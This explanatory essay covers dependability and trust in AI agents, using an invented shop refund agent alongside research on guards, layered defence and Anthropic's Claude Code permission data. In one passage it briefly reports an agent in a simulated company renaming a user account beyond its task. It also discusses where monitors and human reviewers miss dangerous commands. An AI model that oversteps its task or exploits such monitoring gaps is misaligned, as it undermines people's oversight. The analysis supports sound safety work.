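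A shop can find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. It can ask each model separately whether a customer paid more than £40 and whether the customer paid £40 or less. A model that says yes to both must be wrong once, and if both models do so, they share an error. The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that make the same mistake will pass if each one's answers are consistent. The models a shop would most want to use are likely to be the most consistent, so the check will probably reveal the least about them.

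### Depending on another agent for a goal

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents pursue their own goals, use "dependence" in another sense. In work from the 1990s by Jaime Sichman, Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues, agent A depends on agent B for a goal if A's plan needs an action or resource that A cannot supply but B can. A dependence network records which agents in a group depend on which others, for which goal and for what action or resource.

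The network also shows how strong an agent's position is. If either of two payment companies can send the shop's refunds, the shop can replace one with the other. But if it needs one company to verify customers and another to move the money, losing either will stop it. Two agents are mutually dependent when each needs the other for a goal they share, which gives them a reason to cooperate. They are reciprocally dependent when each needs the other for a different goal, which gives them a reason to trade. For example, the shop wants its refunds sent and the payment company wants its fee.

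This sense of dependence concerns what A cannot do without B, whereas the 2004 definition concerns what happens to A when B goes wrong. A system can have one without the other. A shop whose staff could easily process every refund by hand doesn't need the agent to reach its goal, but if it lets the agent pay refunds without any checks, it is totally dependent on the agent in the 2004 sense. Two programs on the same computer may need nothing from each other, yet one can crash the other by using up the memory. Conversely, a shop may be unable to pay anyone without its bank but cope well with short outages by queuing payments.

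The goal-based account usefully records why a system relies on another and whether alternatives exist, but it includes little about how often the chosen partner fails or how much damage those failures do. A shop planning its refund service needs both kinds of information, because being able to replace the agent later doesn't protect customers from the mistakes it makes before then.

### Three remedies

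If B is not dependable enough for what A requires, Avižienis and colleagues recommend improving B, reducing A's dependence on it, or adding fault tolerance. In the formula, improving the refund agent lowers *f*, and adding a checker raises *c*. The shop can also reduce its dependence by giving the agent less of the work. If the agent handles a share *u* of requests and its errors are evenly spread, it causes a failure on *uf*(1 − *c*) of all requests. The staff who handle the rest will also make mistakes, which the shop has to count separately.

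Halving the agent's error rate halves the number of wrong refunds only if coverage stays the same. Suppose the developers study the errors that the half-blind checker reports and eliminate all 100 errors a month that it can detect. The agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the checker can't detect any of the remaining errors. Coverage drops to zero, and customers receive 100 wrong refunds a month, down only slightly from 110. If the developers had instead eliminated the 100 errors in the blind spot, the checker would have caught 90% of the rest, and customers would have received only ten wrong refunds a month. Developers who use the checker's reports to improve the agent should therefore look for errors in other ways too, such as through complaints or an audit.

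Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking errors can hide the gradual loss of a fault-tolerant system's protection. If the checker corrects the agent's refunds without reporting the errors, customers may stay happy while the agent gets steadily worse, until it makes an error the checker can't correct. They recommend combining masking with error detection. For the shop, this means recording the errors the checker catches and investigating any increase.

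### Guards and layered defence

A guard is a separate component that checks another's output or actions and blocks any that break stated limits. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from how engineers justify confidence in critical systems such as aircraft controls. Testing alone cannot show that failures are as rare as such systems require, so engineers also rely on understanding how the system works. Nobody understands machine-learning components in the necessary detail, so Bloomfield and Rushby rest as much of the safety argument as possible on a simpler guard that people do understand. This reasoning applies however capable the model is, since even a very good model may fail in ways that nobody can rule out.

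In one of their examples, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft within a permitted area. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can show that the aircraft will stay in the area without showing anything about the AI. The shop could do something similar with ordinary code that refuses any payment above the price of the order or to a card other than the customer's. This would stop misdirected payments whatever error the agent had made, as long as the order records are right. It wouldn't stop a refund that is slightly too small, or a message that discloses another customer's data.

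Simple guards tend to be crude, so engineers often add other protection that acts before them. Nuclear power plants have an operational system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops it if safety limits are broken. The safety argument rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces how often the plant shuts down, which is disruptive and expensive.

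*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same layered defence to driverless cars. Suppose the main driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency braking system, which cannot tell a box from a rock, will brake hard at the last moment and may cause a collision from behind. An intermediate safety system could treat the object as a possible hazard earlier and make the car change lanes. The intermediate system uses machine learning, so nobody can guarantee that it will work, but it only has to make emergency braking rare. Showing that it does so takes much weaker evidence than showing that the car is safe.

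### "Safe AI" or "safe use of AI"

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, present a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". Supporters of the first seek assurance of the model itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards, while supporters of the second place little trust in the model and surround it with guards, diverse components and layers of defence. Bloomfield and Rushby strongly favour the second approach, and urge people to "stop trying to align AI models" and to engineer the surrounding system. In their longer report they are more conciliatory, placing the two approaches on a spectrum and accepting that many systems will need both.

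Their best argument against relying on a model's internal safeguards is that these are prone to common-mode failure, because safeguards that developers train into a model use the same understanding of the situation as the rest of the model. If the refund agent misreads a request, any internal rule about proper refunds will apply to the misreading. An external guard may still be right when the model is wrong.

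But external guards often have the same weakness, because many need machine learning to perceive the world. A conventional program can check whether a driverless car's planned route would hit any of the pedestrians the car has detected. But if the car's cameras and software have missed a pedestrian, a guard that relies on their output will miss that pedestrian too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, and count a system as "assuredly guarded" only if its guard uses no AI or machine learning. They class a driverless car whose guard relies on AI perception as unassuredly guarded.

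Giving the guard its own sensors and software should help, but the components still have to work together. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, its radar and laser sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The fault lay in the software that combined the sensors' data. It kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

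It is also hard to say how much protection diversity provides. If a main system and its guard each fail once in 10,000 demands, and they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic, since the same situations may be difficult for both systems. Much earlier, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. The recent results on language models also cast doubt on independence. Anyone who uses one language model to guard another should measure how often both are wrong at once, rather than multiply their error rates.

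People who seek assurance of the model can argue that guards don't make their work unnecessary. If a guard needs machine learning to detect a pedestrian or interpret a message, someone still has to find out how well that component works, and using it in a guard doesn't make it easier to examine. The guard's task may be narrower, though, which would leave developers less to verify. An emergency braking system has to detect only that something is in the way, and a checker for personal data has to recognise only names, addresses and order numbers that belong to someone else.

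No specification defines a correct answer for everything a general-purpose model might do. Developers can test a model for general qualities, such as honesty or refusing to help with crimes, but without a specification they cannot show that it will do a job correctly. The same problem affects guards, which need specified limits to enforce. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify and check when a general-purpose model does whatever office work comes up.

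They propose assessing the application instead of the model. The refund service can have a specification, even though the language model inside the refund agent may have none. The shop knows what each customer paid, what its policy allows and which card the money should go to, so it can identify the serious errors in advance and build guards against many of them. Some other tasks allow a stronger check. If a model writes a mathematical proof or a timetable, conventional software can often verify the result regardless of how the model produced it.

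The case for safe use of AI is convincing for work of this kind, because the guard has reliable information that doesn't pass through the model and can check that information against a clear limit. The case is weaker where the guard has to interpret the same images or messages as the model it checks, and the quality of the learned components matters a great deal there. It is weakest for a general assistant with access to someone's email, files and bank account, because its users may not know what they want from it until they see the result. Until developers can specify such an assistant's work more closely, the most practical of the three remedies may be to reduce dependence on it, for instance by letting it draft payments but not send them.

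## Trust as accepted dependence

A shop that pays whatever its refund agent orders depends on the agent totally. Under the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, the shop also trusts the agent if that dependence is accepted. System A's dependence on system B is accepted when A, or someone acting on A's behalf, judges the level of dependence acceptable. That judgement may be written into a contract, but it may also be implicit, "even unthinking", or unwilling, because A has no alternative to B.

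Someone else may have to judge on A's behalf because A need not be a person. The shop's accounting software depends on the agent for correct records but cannot judge anything. In the invented example, several parties depend on the agent at once, and the form of acceptance differs from one to the next:

| Who depends on the agent | What helps if the agent fails | Form of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
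| The shop | Staff can top up a small refund or ask for an overpayment back | Explicit, in a contract with the agent's supplier |
| The accounting software | Nothing, since it records every refund it receives | On its behalf, and perhaps unthinking, by whoever connected it |
| A customer owed £40 | A complaint, if the customer notices the error | Implicit in using the shop |
| A customer whose address goes to a stranger | Nothing | Unwilling, since the shop offers no other way to claim |

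Avižienis and colleagues set no conditions on who may accept a dependence on someone else's behalf. The shop could therefore accept the risk of a data leak for its customers, who would bear most of the harm. Anyone who applies the definition should ask who accepted the dependence, as well as whether anyone did.

### Trust as a lack of safeguards

Avižienis and colleagues also propose measuring A's trust in B by the extent to which A lacks means of tolerating B's failures. If A tolerates a share *c* of them, the measure is 1 − *c*. For a shop whose checks catch 90% of the agent's errors, the measure is 0.1.

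The same quantity, 1 − *c*, measures both trust and dependence. That is reasonable if running a system without safeguards amounts to accepting dependence on it, but the number then does not measure anything about the acceptance itself. A shop that weighed the risks for a month and a shop that never thought about them both score 100% if neither checks anything.

Providing a safeguard also does not ensure that it works. If the shop installs a checker that catches nothing, its managers may believe that they trust the agent very little, because they have provided a means of tolerating errors. Measuring the checker's coverage is more useful, because it reveals that every error reaches a customer. The shop has also started to trust the checker, as happens whenever a safeguard takes over some of the risk.

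Avižienis and colleagues write that A "need not assume responsibility for" B's failures to the extent that it trusts B. They mean only that A need not provide ways of tolerating those failures. The shop still owes its customers the right refunds, however much it trusts the agent that calculates them.

Because the measure counts only safeguards, A's trust in B doesn't depend on A's opinion of B. A manager who thinks the agent is incompetent but hasn't yet added any checks trusts it completely by this measure. If the manager has a clerk recalculate every refund, trust is very low, even if the manager admires the agent.

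Under this measure, being trusted also differs from being trustworthy. A trustworthy system deserves trust, and Avižienis and colleagues treat trustworthiness as essentially equivalent to dependability. If the shop cannot accept ten misdirected payments a month, the unchecked agent is trusted but not trustworthy. An agent that always got refunds right would be trustworthy even if the shop never let it pay one.

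In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) separate a user's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness, which they want assessors to establish objectively against standards. But they blur this distinction by defining a trustworthiness quality as a property that "promotes reliance or enables adoption" in the view of people with a stake in the system. A friendly tone might promote reliance on the refund agent as effectively as accuracy does, without making the agent any more deserving of that reliance.

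Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, meaning the security constraints that a system or an organisation has to obey. Suppose the shop's policy forbids showing one customer's data to another. If the agent can read every customer's record and send messages, it is trusted with respect to that policy, whether or not anyone considers it trustworthy. If ordinary code gives the agent only the record of the customer it is dealing with, the agent can no longer break the policy in this way, and the code becomes the trusted component. Because each trusted component is a risk to the policy, security engineers try to have as few of them as they can.

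The two usages differ when protection is partial. With a checker that catches 95% of leaks, the shop's trust in the agent is 5% by the 2004 measure. A security engineer would still call the agent trusted, because its failure can break the policy. The stricter usage makes sense when someone is attacking the system, since an attacker who finds the errors the checker misses can produce them repeatedly. For accidental errors, the proportion is more informative.

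### Definitions that start from the mind

Most other accounts treat trust as a state of mind. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, whether or not it can monitor or control the other party. The trusting party is willing because it expects the other to do something important to it. Trust is therefore a willingness to take a risk, whether or not the risk is taken. For example, a manager might be willing to let the refund agent pay customers unchecked, while head office insists on a clerk. The manager trusts the agent under this definition, but trust by the 2004 measure would still be low.

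Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they will not risk bringing any. An engineer could make a similar point about the refund agent. If it always underpays customers who used a discount code, the shop can predict the error and should route those requests to staff.

Their definition covers only parties that the trusting person perceives as acting of their own volition. Under it, a customer can trust the refund agent if they see it as a kind of colleague, but not if they see it as a cash machine. The 2004 definition applies to both customers and to the accounting software.

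Mayer and colleagues leave the content of the expectation fairly open. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, break it down into separate beliefs. To trust *y* with a task, *x* must believe that *y* is able to do it, that *y* will actually do it, and that *x* needs *y* or is at least better off relying on *y*. They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying how strongly *x* believes three things:

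degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance

Opportunity is *x*'s confidence that circumstances will let *y* do the task, ability is *x*'s confidence that *y* can do it, and performance is *x*'s confidence that *y* will carry it out. Multiplying the three treats them as independent.

Castelfranchi and Falcone developed this account partly in answer to the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk in commerce. They concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability. But the same probability can arise from different beliefs, which call for different remedies. Suppose one manager is 90% confident that the payment system will be working and 80% confident that the agent can calculate the refund, while another manager has the reverse. If both are certain that the agent will go through with the task, both have a degree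 of trust of 0.72. The first manager should improve the agent, and the second the payment system.

A person can have a high degree of trust and still not delegate the task, because Castelfranchi and Falcone treat relying as a further decision that also depends on how much risk the person will accept. They allow for a limit on acceptable damage, however unlikely the damage or large the gain. For example, a shop might let the agent send £40 without approval but never £40,000. In their account, only something with goals and beliefs can trust, so the accounting software is again excluded.

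In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust requires more than a belief or a decision. For her, trusting people means relying on their good will, while merely relying on them means counting on their habits, fears or self-interest. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. According to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely accept that trust is more than mere reliance, and many would say that people rely on a chair without trusting it.

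Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". "Accepted vulnerability" is very close to "accepted dependence", but the rest of the definition would exclude most machines. Unless the refund agent has something like good will, its users can rely on it but not trust it.

Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with something A values, and B usually has some discretion over how to look after it. B can therefore betray the trust by doing too much. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple betrays the parents' trust in this way, even if the babysitter meant well. This part of Baier's account also fits AI agents well. The agent in the simulated company went beyond its task when it renamed a user account to get round a missing colleague. The 2004 measure doesn't include such a limit, so its users have to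 write one into the description of the agent's function.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses a contract to specify what a person trusts a model to do. It calls a model trustworthy to a contract *C* if the model can maintain *C*. A person trusts the model to *C* if they perceive it as trustworthy to *C* and accept vulnerability to its actions. For example, a contract might require a refund agent to pay only the customer who placed the order. Someone could trust the agent to keep this contract without trusting it to get the amount right.

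The contract should also specify the context. If all of the refund agent's errors come from the hardest 10% of requests, as in an earlier variant of the example, a shop that can recognise those requests has good reason to trust the agent with the rest. The agent and its overall error rate of 2% are unchanged, but the shop now knows where the errors occur.

Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted. For example, if users trust a model because of its attractive interface, making its predictions worse would not change their trust. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The shop could give its clerk a batch of simulated refunds with an error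 rate of 10% instead of 2%, and see whether the clerk checks more carefully.

Trust based on a model's attractive interface is unwarranted, but the model may still be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which can be unwarranted. The shop that never checked its agent's payments might have appropriate trust in its current agent. But that trust would probably remain even if an update made the agent much worse.

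### Expectation and coercion

Compared with these accounts, accepted dependence can seem to define something other than trust. A shop might expect its agent to make many mistakes but consider the refunds too small to be worth checking. The shop trusts the agent by the 2004 definition, but Mayer and colleagues would disagree because the shop does not expect the agent to perform.

The definition also counts people as trusting when they have no choice. Mayer and colleagues note that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate without trust. Baier makes the same point with the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there "with suspicion and anxiety", and Baier says they rely on the shop without trusting it.

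Someone auditing the refund service has to find everyone whom the agent's failures would hurt and who has no protection. The number of wrong refunds does not depend on what the manager expected, and customers with no other way to claim are more exposed than those who could go elsewhere. An audit that listed only willing and confident trust would therefore leave out the people who most need the shop to add a safeguard. Mayer and colleagues and Baier surely use "trust" in a sense closer to ordinary English, but that sense is better suited to describing the customers' feelings than to auditing the service.

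The word "accepted" still doesn't fit every case. A customer who has no other way to recover £40 has judged that claiming is better than losing the money, which is different from judging the risk acceptable. If the customer tells the shop that the risk is unacceptable and claims anyway, there is dependence but, strictly, no acceptance, even though the amount of untolerated failure is the same as for a willing customer. An auditor can therefore record that amount and the form of acceptance separately, as in the table above, and treat "no alternative" as a problem to fix rather than as consent.

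The 2004 measure leaves out expectation, so it describes the safeguards that exist today but not the beliefs that affect which of them will exist next year. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, over-confident people control the other party less, take more risks, work less accurately and are slow to repair what goes wrong. People with too little confidence miss good opportunities, wait for proof they don't need and impose rules that stop a competent partner from using its judgement. An auditor predicting whether the shop's checks will last therefore needs to know what the staff believe about the agent.

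### Contractual trust and dependability

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the contractual kind of trust is the same thing as dependability. They begin with the security writer Bruce Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend's character and motives, which is interpersonal trust. Their trust in the postal service to deliver it is social, because it relies on the rules, management and law that constrain what the service does.

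Bloomfield and Rushby treat the rules behind social trust as contracts, which makes social trust the same as the contractual trust that Jacovi and Miller describe. They treat failure to uphold a contract as a hazard, and vulnerability as the harm that failure causes to whoever trusted the system. A system is trustworthy to a contract when there is assurance that it will meet the contract, which serves as its requirements. They consider interpersonal trust inappropriate for AI, because a chatbot's human manner gives no sound technical basis for predicting when its safeguards will hold.

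The argument works for trustworthiness but not for trust, which Jacovi and Miller define partly by what a person perceives. Once the shop has a contract that specifies whom the agent may pay and how much, finding out whether the agent deserves trust is an ordinary engineering problem. But assurance that the agent keeps its contract won't show whether the clerk is watching it.

Contracts can also be wrong, like the shop's written rule, which did not account for discount codes. Contractual trust therefore reduces to dependability only if the contract describes the system's function correctly.

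Bloomfield and Rushby also think it is difficult to find a contract that is useful across all applications of a general-purpose model, and to enforce it. They mention Claude's constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, as one template for a general contract. They would want an external guard to enforce such a contract, but doubt that any guard can yet apply principles such as honesty and fairness with strong assurance.

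### Whether acceptance follows dependability

There are long-standing reasons to doubt that people accept systems to the extent that the systems are dependable. If they did, the difference between trusted and trustworthy would matter little in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known pattern in which people supervising automation either ignore it or trust it completely. Jacovi and Miller cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy, and an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists came to trust models without good grounds.

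The most detailed recent numbers come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command unless the user has already allowed that type of command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it finds dangerous. Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, so the comparison between the two modes calls for more caution than the figures on what people did.

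Users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show over-reliance, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. To find out how carefully users were reviewing requests, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

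By the 2004 measure, the testers trusted the agent with 86% of its dangerous commands, though probably few of them would have said so. People may stop reading requests when all the earlier ones were harmless, which would explain the decline within sessions, but testers who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

In Anthropic's counts, the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore harder than average for people to spot too. Shared difficulty of this kind also reduces the value of a second program or a second model.

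The testers were working on someone else's code, and nothing bad would happen to them if it broke. Jacovi and Miller argue that an experiment in which people face no risk doesn't measure trust. Programmers may well read more carefully when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

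Outside the experiment, many users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission request, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. These users chose deliberately to write a rule, but they may not have meant to accept every command it allows.

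In a study Anthropic published earlier in 2026, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Interrupting is also a way to tolerate failures, so the rise in automatic approval overstates the rise in trust. However, it helps only if a person notices the failure in time, and interrupting the agent after it has deleted a database won't restore the data.

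In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, for users who had not already chosen another setting. Such a default is a clear case of acceptance on someone's behalf. Users who read the notice and agree accept the classifier explicitly, while those who close it unread accept it without thinking. Judged by the experiment, both groups are better protected than if they were approving commands themselves, but they now depend on a classifier that missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

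Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people caught so little in an experiment. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just unhelpful, but the gap also suggests that people review properly when a decision seems worth their time. A plan arrives once and takes some reading, whereas requests for permission arrive by the dozen.

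There is less evidence that people rely on systems too little. Anthropic's earlier study describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported this with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate was for a 50% success rate, so a user who declines to hand over such a task may be relying on the model the right amount. Showing under-reliance would require finding cases where people rejected or redid work that was good enough for its purpose, and measuring what they lost by doing so.

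An aviation accident is a case of this kind, although it involved instruments rather than AI. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which the right engine supplied the cabin air, so they concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine and were dependable enough, but the pilots didn't depend on them and kept to their own explanation. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died near Kegworth.

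### A clerk who gets used to the agent

The invented refund example can illustrate the gradual loss of attention that Anthropic measured. The shop asks a clerk to approve every refund before payment. At first the clerk reads each one closely and catches 95% of the agent's errors. After some months of seeing mostly correct refunds, the clerk approves them faster and catches 60%. The agent still gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong.

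| Invented figures | Attentive clerk | Clerk used to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 60% |
| Share untolerated, 1 − *c* | 5% | 40% |
| Errors caught each month | 190 | 120 |
| Errors reaching customers each month | 10 | 80 |

By the 2004 measure, the shop's trust in the agent has risen eightfold, although nobody decided to trust it more. The contract with the supplier is the same, the clerk still approves every refund, and a manager who asked would be told that a person checks the agent's work. If the clerk's lapses affect small and severe errors equally, customers now suffer four severe errors a month instead of one every two months.

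The shop may even mistake the change for an improvement, because if it counts only the errors the clerk corrects, the agent's error rate appears to fall from 1.9% to 1.2%. A manager who sees this might give the clerk additional duties, which would lower the true coverage further and make the agent appear even better.

A moderate improvement in the agent would not necessarily help either. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors, 100 a month, and the clerk relaxes as a result and misses 40% of them. Then 40 errors reach customers each month, four times as many as when the agent was worse but the clerk was attentive. If the clerk still caught only 60% of errors, the agent would have to make just 25 a month, an eighth of the original number, to bring the number reaching customers back down to ten. Bloomfield and Rushby fear a similar effect on a larger scale. They expect that as general-purpose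 models improve, people who build applications on them will trust them more and cut back their external checks, which could make the applications less dependable.

Checking refunds less closely may be sensible. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that looking for more evidence about another party stops being worthwhile once the effort outweighs what the evidence contributes to the decision, and the same applies to refunds. If close reading takes the clerk an extra 30 seconds per request, it takes about 83 hours a month and catches 70 more errors, or more than an hour of work for each one. That much time is worth spending to catch a payment to a stranger, but not a refund that is a few pence short. The shop could therefore tell the clerk to skim the amounts and read the names carefully, whereas a clerk whose attention fades is likely to check both badly.

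To notice the change, the shop needs to measure the clerk's coverage directly. It could borrow Anthropic's method and plant 20 wrong refunds among each month's requests, with a later check that blocks their payment. An attentive clerk would catch about 19 of them, and a clerk who has got used to the agent would catch about 12. Some of the planted refunds should be made out to the wrong person, because the clerk might still notice wrong amounts long after they have stopped reading the names.

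## How frequent and how severe failures may be

Customers of the invented shop receive ten wrong refunds a month when the clerk is attentive, and 80 when the clerk has got used to the agent. Under the second definition of dependability, a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Judging whether the refund service is dependable therefore requires putting numbers on "acceptable".

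### A limit for each level of severity

Avižienis and colleagues suggest ranking failures by severity and giving each level a maximum acceptable probability, for a stated use of the system. If failures at level *i* occur with probability *f*ᵢ and the limit for that level is *L*ᵢ, the system is dependable as long as

*f*ᵢ ≤ *L*ᵢ for every level *i*

Suppose the shop accepts minor failures on 1% of requests and severe failures on 0.01%. With 10,000 requests a month, that allows 100 minor failures and one severe failure. The table applies these limits to the agent alone and to the checkers and clerks from the earlier examples, assuming that each safeguard catches minor and severe errors equally well.

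| Arrangement (invented figures) | Minor failures (limit 1%) | Severe failures (limit 0.01%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1.9% | 0.1% | Fails on both |
| Independent checker | 0.19% | 0.01% | Just passes |
| Checker blind to half of the errors | 1.045% | 0.055% | Fails on both |
| Attentive clerk | 0.095% | 0.005% | Passes |
| Clerk used to the agent | 0.76% | 0.04% | Fails on severe failures only |

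The "or" in the definition matters in the last row. With "and", this arrangement would pass because its minor failures are within their limit, even though four customers a month suffer a severe failure and the shop accepts only one. It would also pass under a single limit of 1% on all failures, since the overall rate is 0.8%.

The limits also determine how good a safeguard has to be. If the agent makes errors of level *i* with probability *e*ᵢ and a safeguard catches a share *c*ᵢ of them, the service meets the limit when *e*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) ≤ *L*ᵢ, or

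*c*ᵢ ≥ 1 − *L*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ

The shop therefore needs to catch at least 47% of minor errors and 90% of severe ones. The half-blind checker, with 45% coverage, narrowly misses the first target and falls far short of the second. The independent checker's 90% coverage meets both but leaves no margin, because at 89% severe failures would exceed the limit. A clerk who skimmed the amounts and caught only 60% of minor errors, but read the names carefully and caught 95% of severe ones, would comfortably meet both targets.

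### Where one level ends and the next begins

Avižienis and colleagues give two reference points for ranking failures. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good. A catastrophic failure does harm that exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude, or "even incommensurably". What counts as harm depends on the attribute. For availability it may be the length of an outage, for safety the danger to life, for confidentiality the type of information disclosed, and for integrity how much data the failure corrupts and whether that data can be restored.

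By these reference points, a refund that is a few pence short is clearly minor. Sending a £40 refund to a stranger costs the shop another £40 and makes the customer wait, so in money alone it is hardly worse than minor. But if the agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the harm could be catastrophic. The refund example counts both of these last two failures as severe. A real shop should separate them, because one a month may be a reasonable limit for misdirected payments but a terrible one for dangerous disclosures.

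The two also differ in whether the shop can put things right afterwards. It can send a payment again, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend considering recovery explicitly when judging risks, and give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm.

### Aviation's one in a billion

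The best-known numerical limits come from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, publishes a guide for manufacturers called *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The guide sorts failures of an aircraft's systems into five classes by their effect on safety and sets an allowable probability for four of them. The fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit.

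| Class | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

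Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as severity multiplied by frequency, so risk would be constant across the table if each class were a hundred times worse than the one before. The classes are too broad for that to be exactly true, since a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 300.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. British regulators arrived at this figure through their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the existing record at about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. Systems in a new design should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

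Checking this total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together. To avoid that, the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The European regulators' guide, *AMJ 25.1309*, states that the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". The derivation shows that the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, a single condition at the limit would produce 0.09 expected accidents, and 100 such conditions would produce nine.

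The FAA says that these values are not goals for accident rates, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. It accepts results up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, which is sensible given how uncertain such calculations are. Above all, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, almost regardless of its estimated probability. Manufacturers need to show that a catastrophe would require a combination of failures that don't share a cause.

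None of this helps with a danger that nobody has analysed properly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a faulty sensor led MCAS, the flight control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. Bloomfield and Rushby call these crashes an egregious example of failure in setting safety requirements, because the developers had not dealt with how likely and how dangerous a fault in that one sensor was.

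### Safety integrity levels
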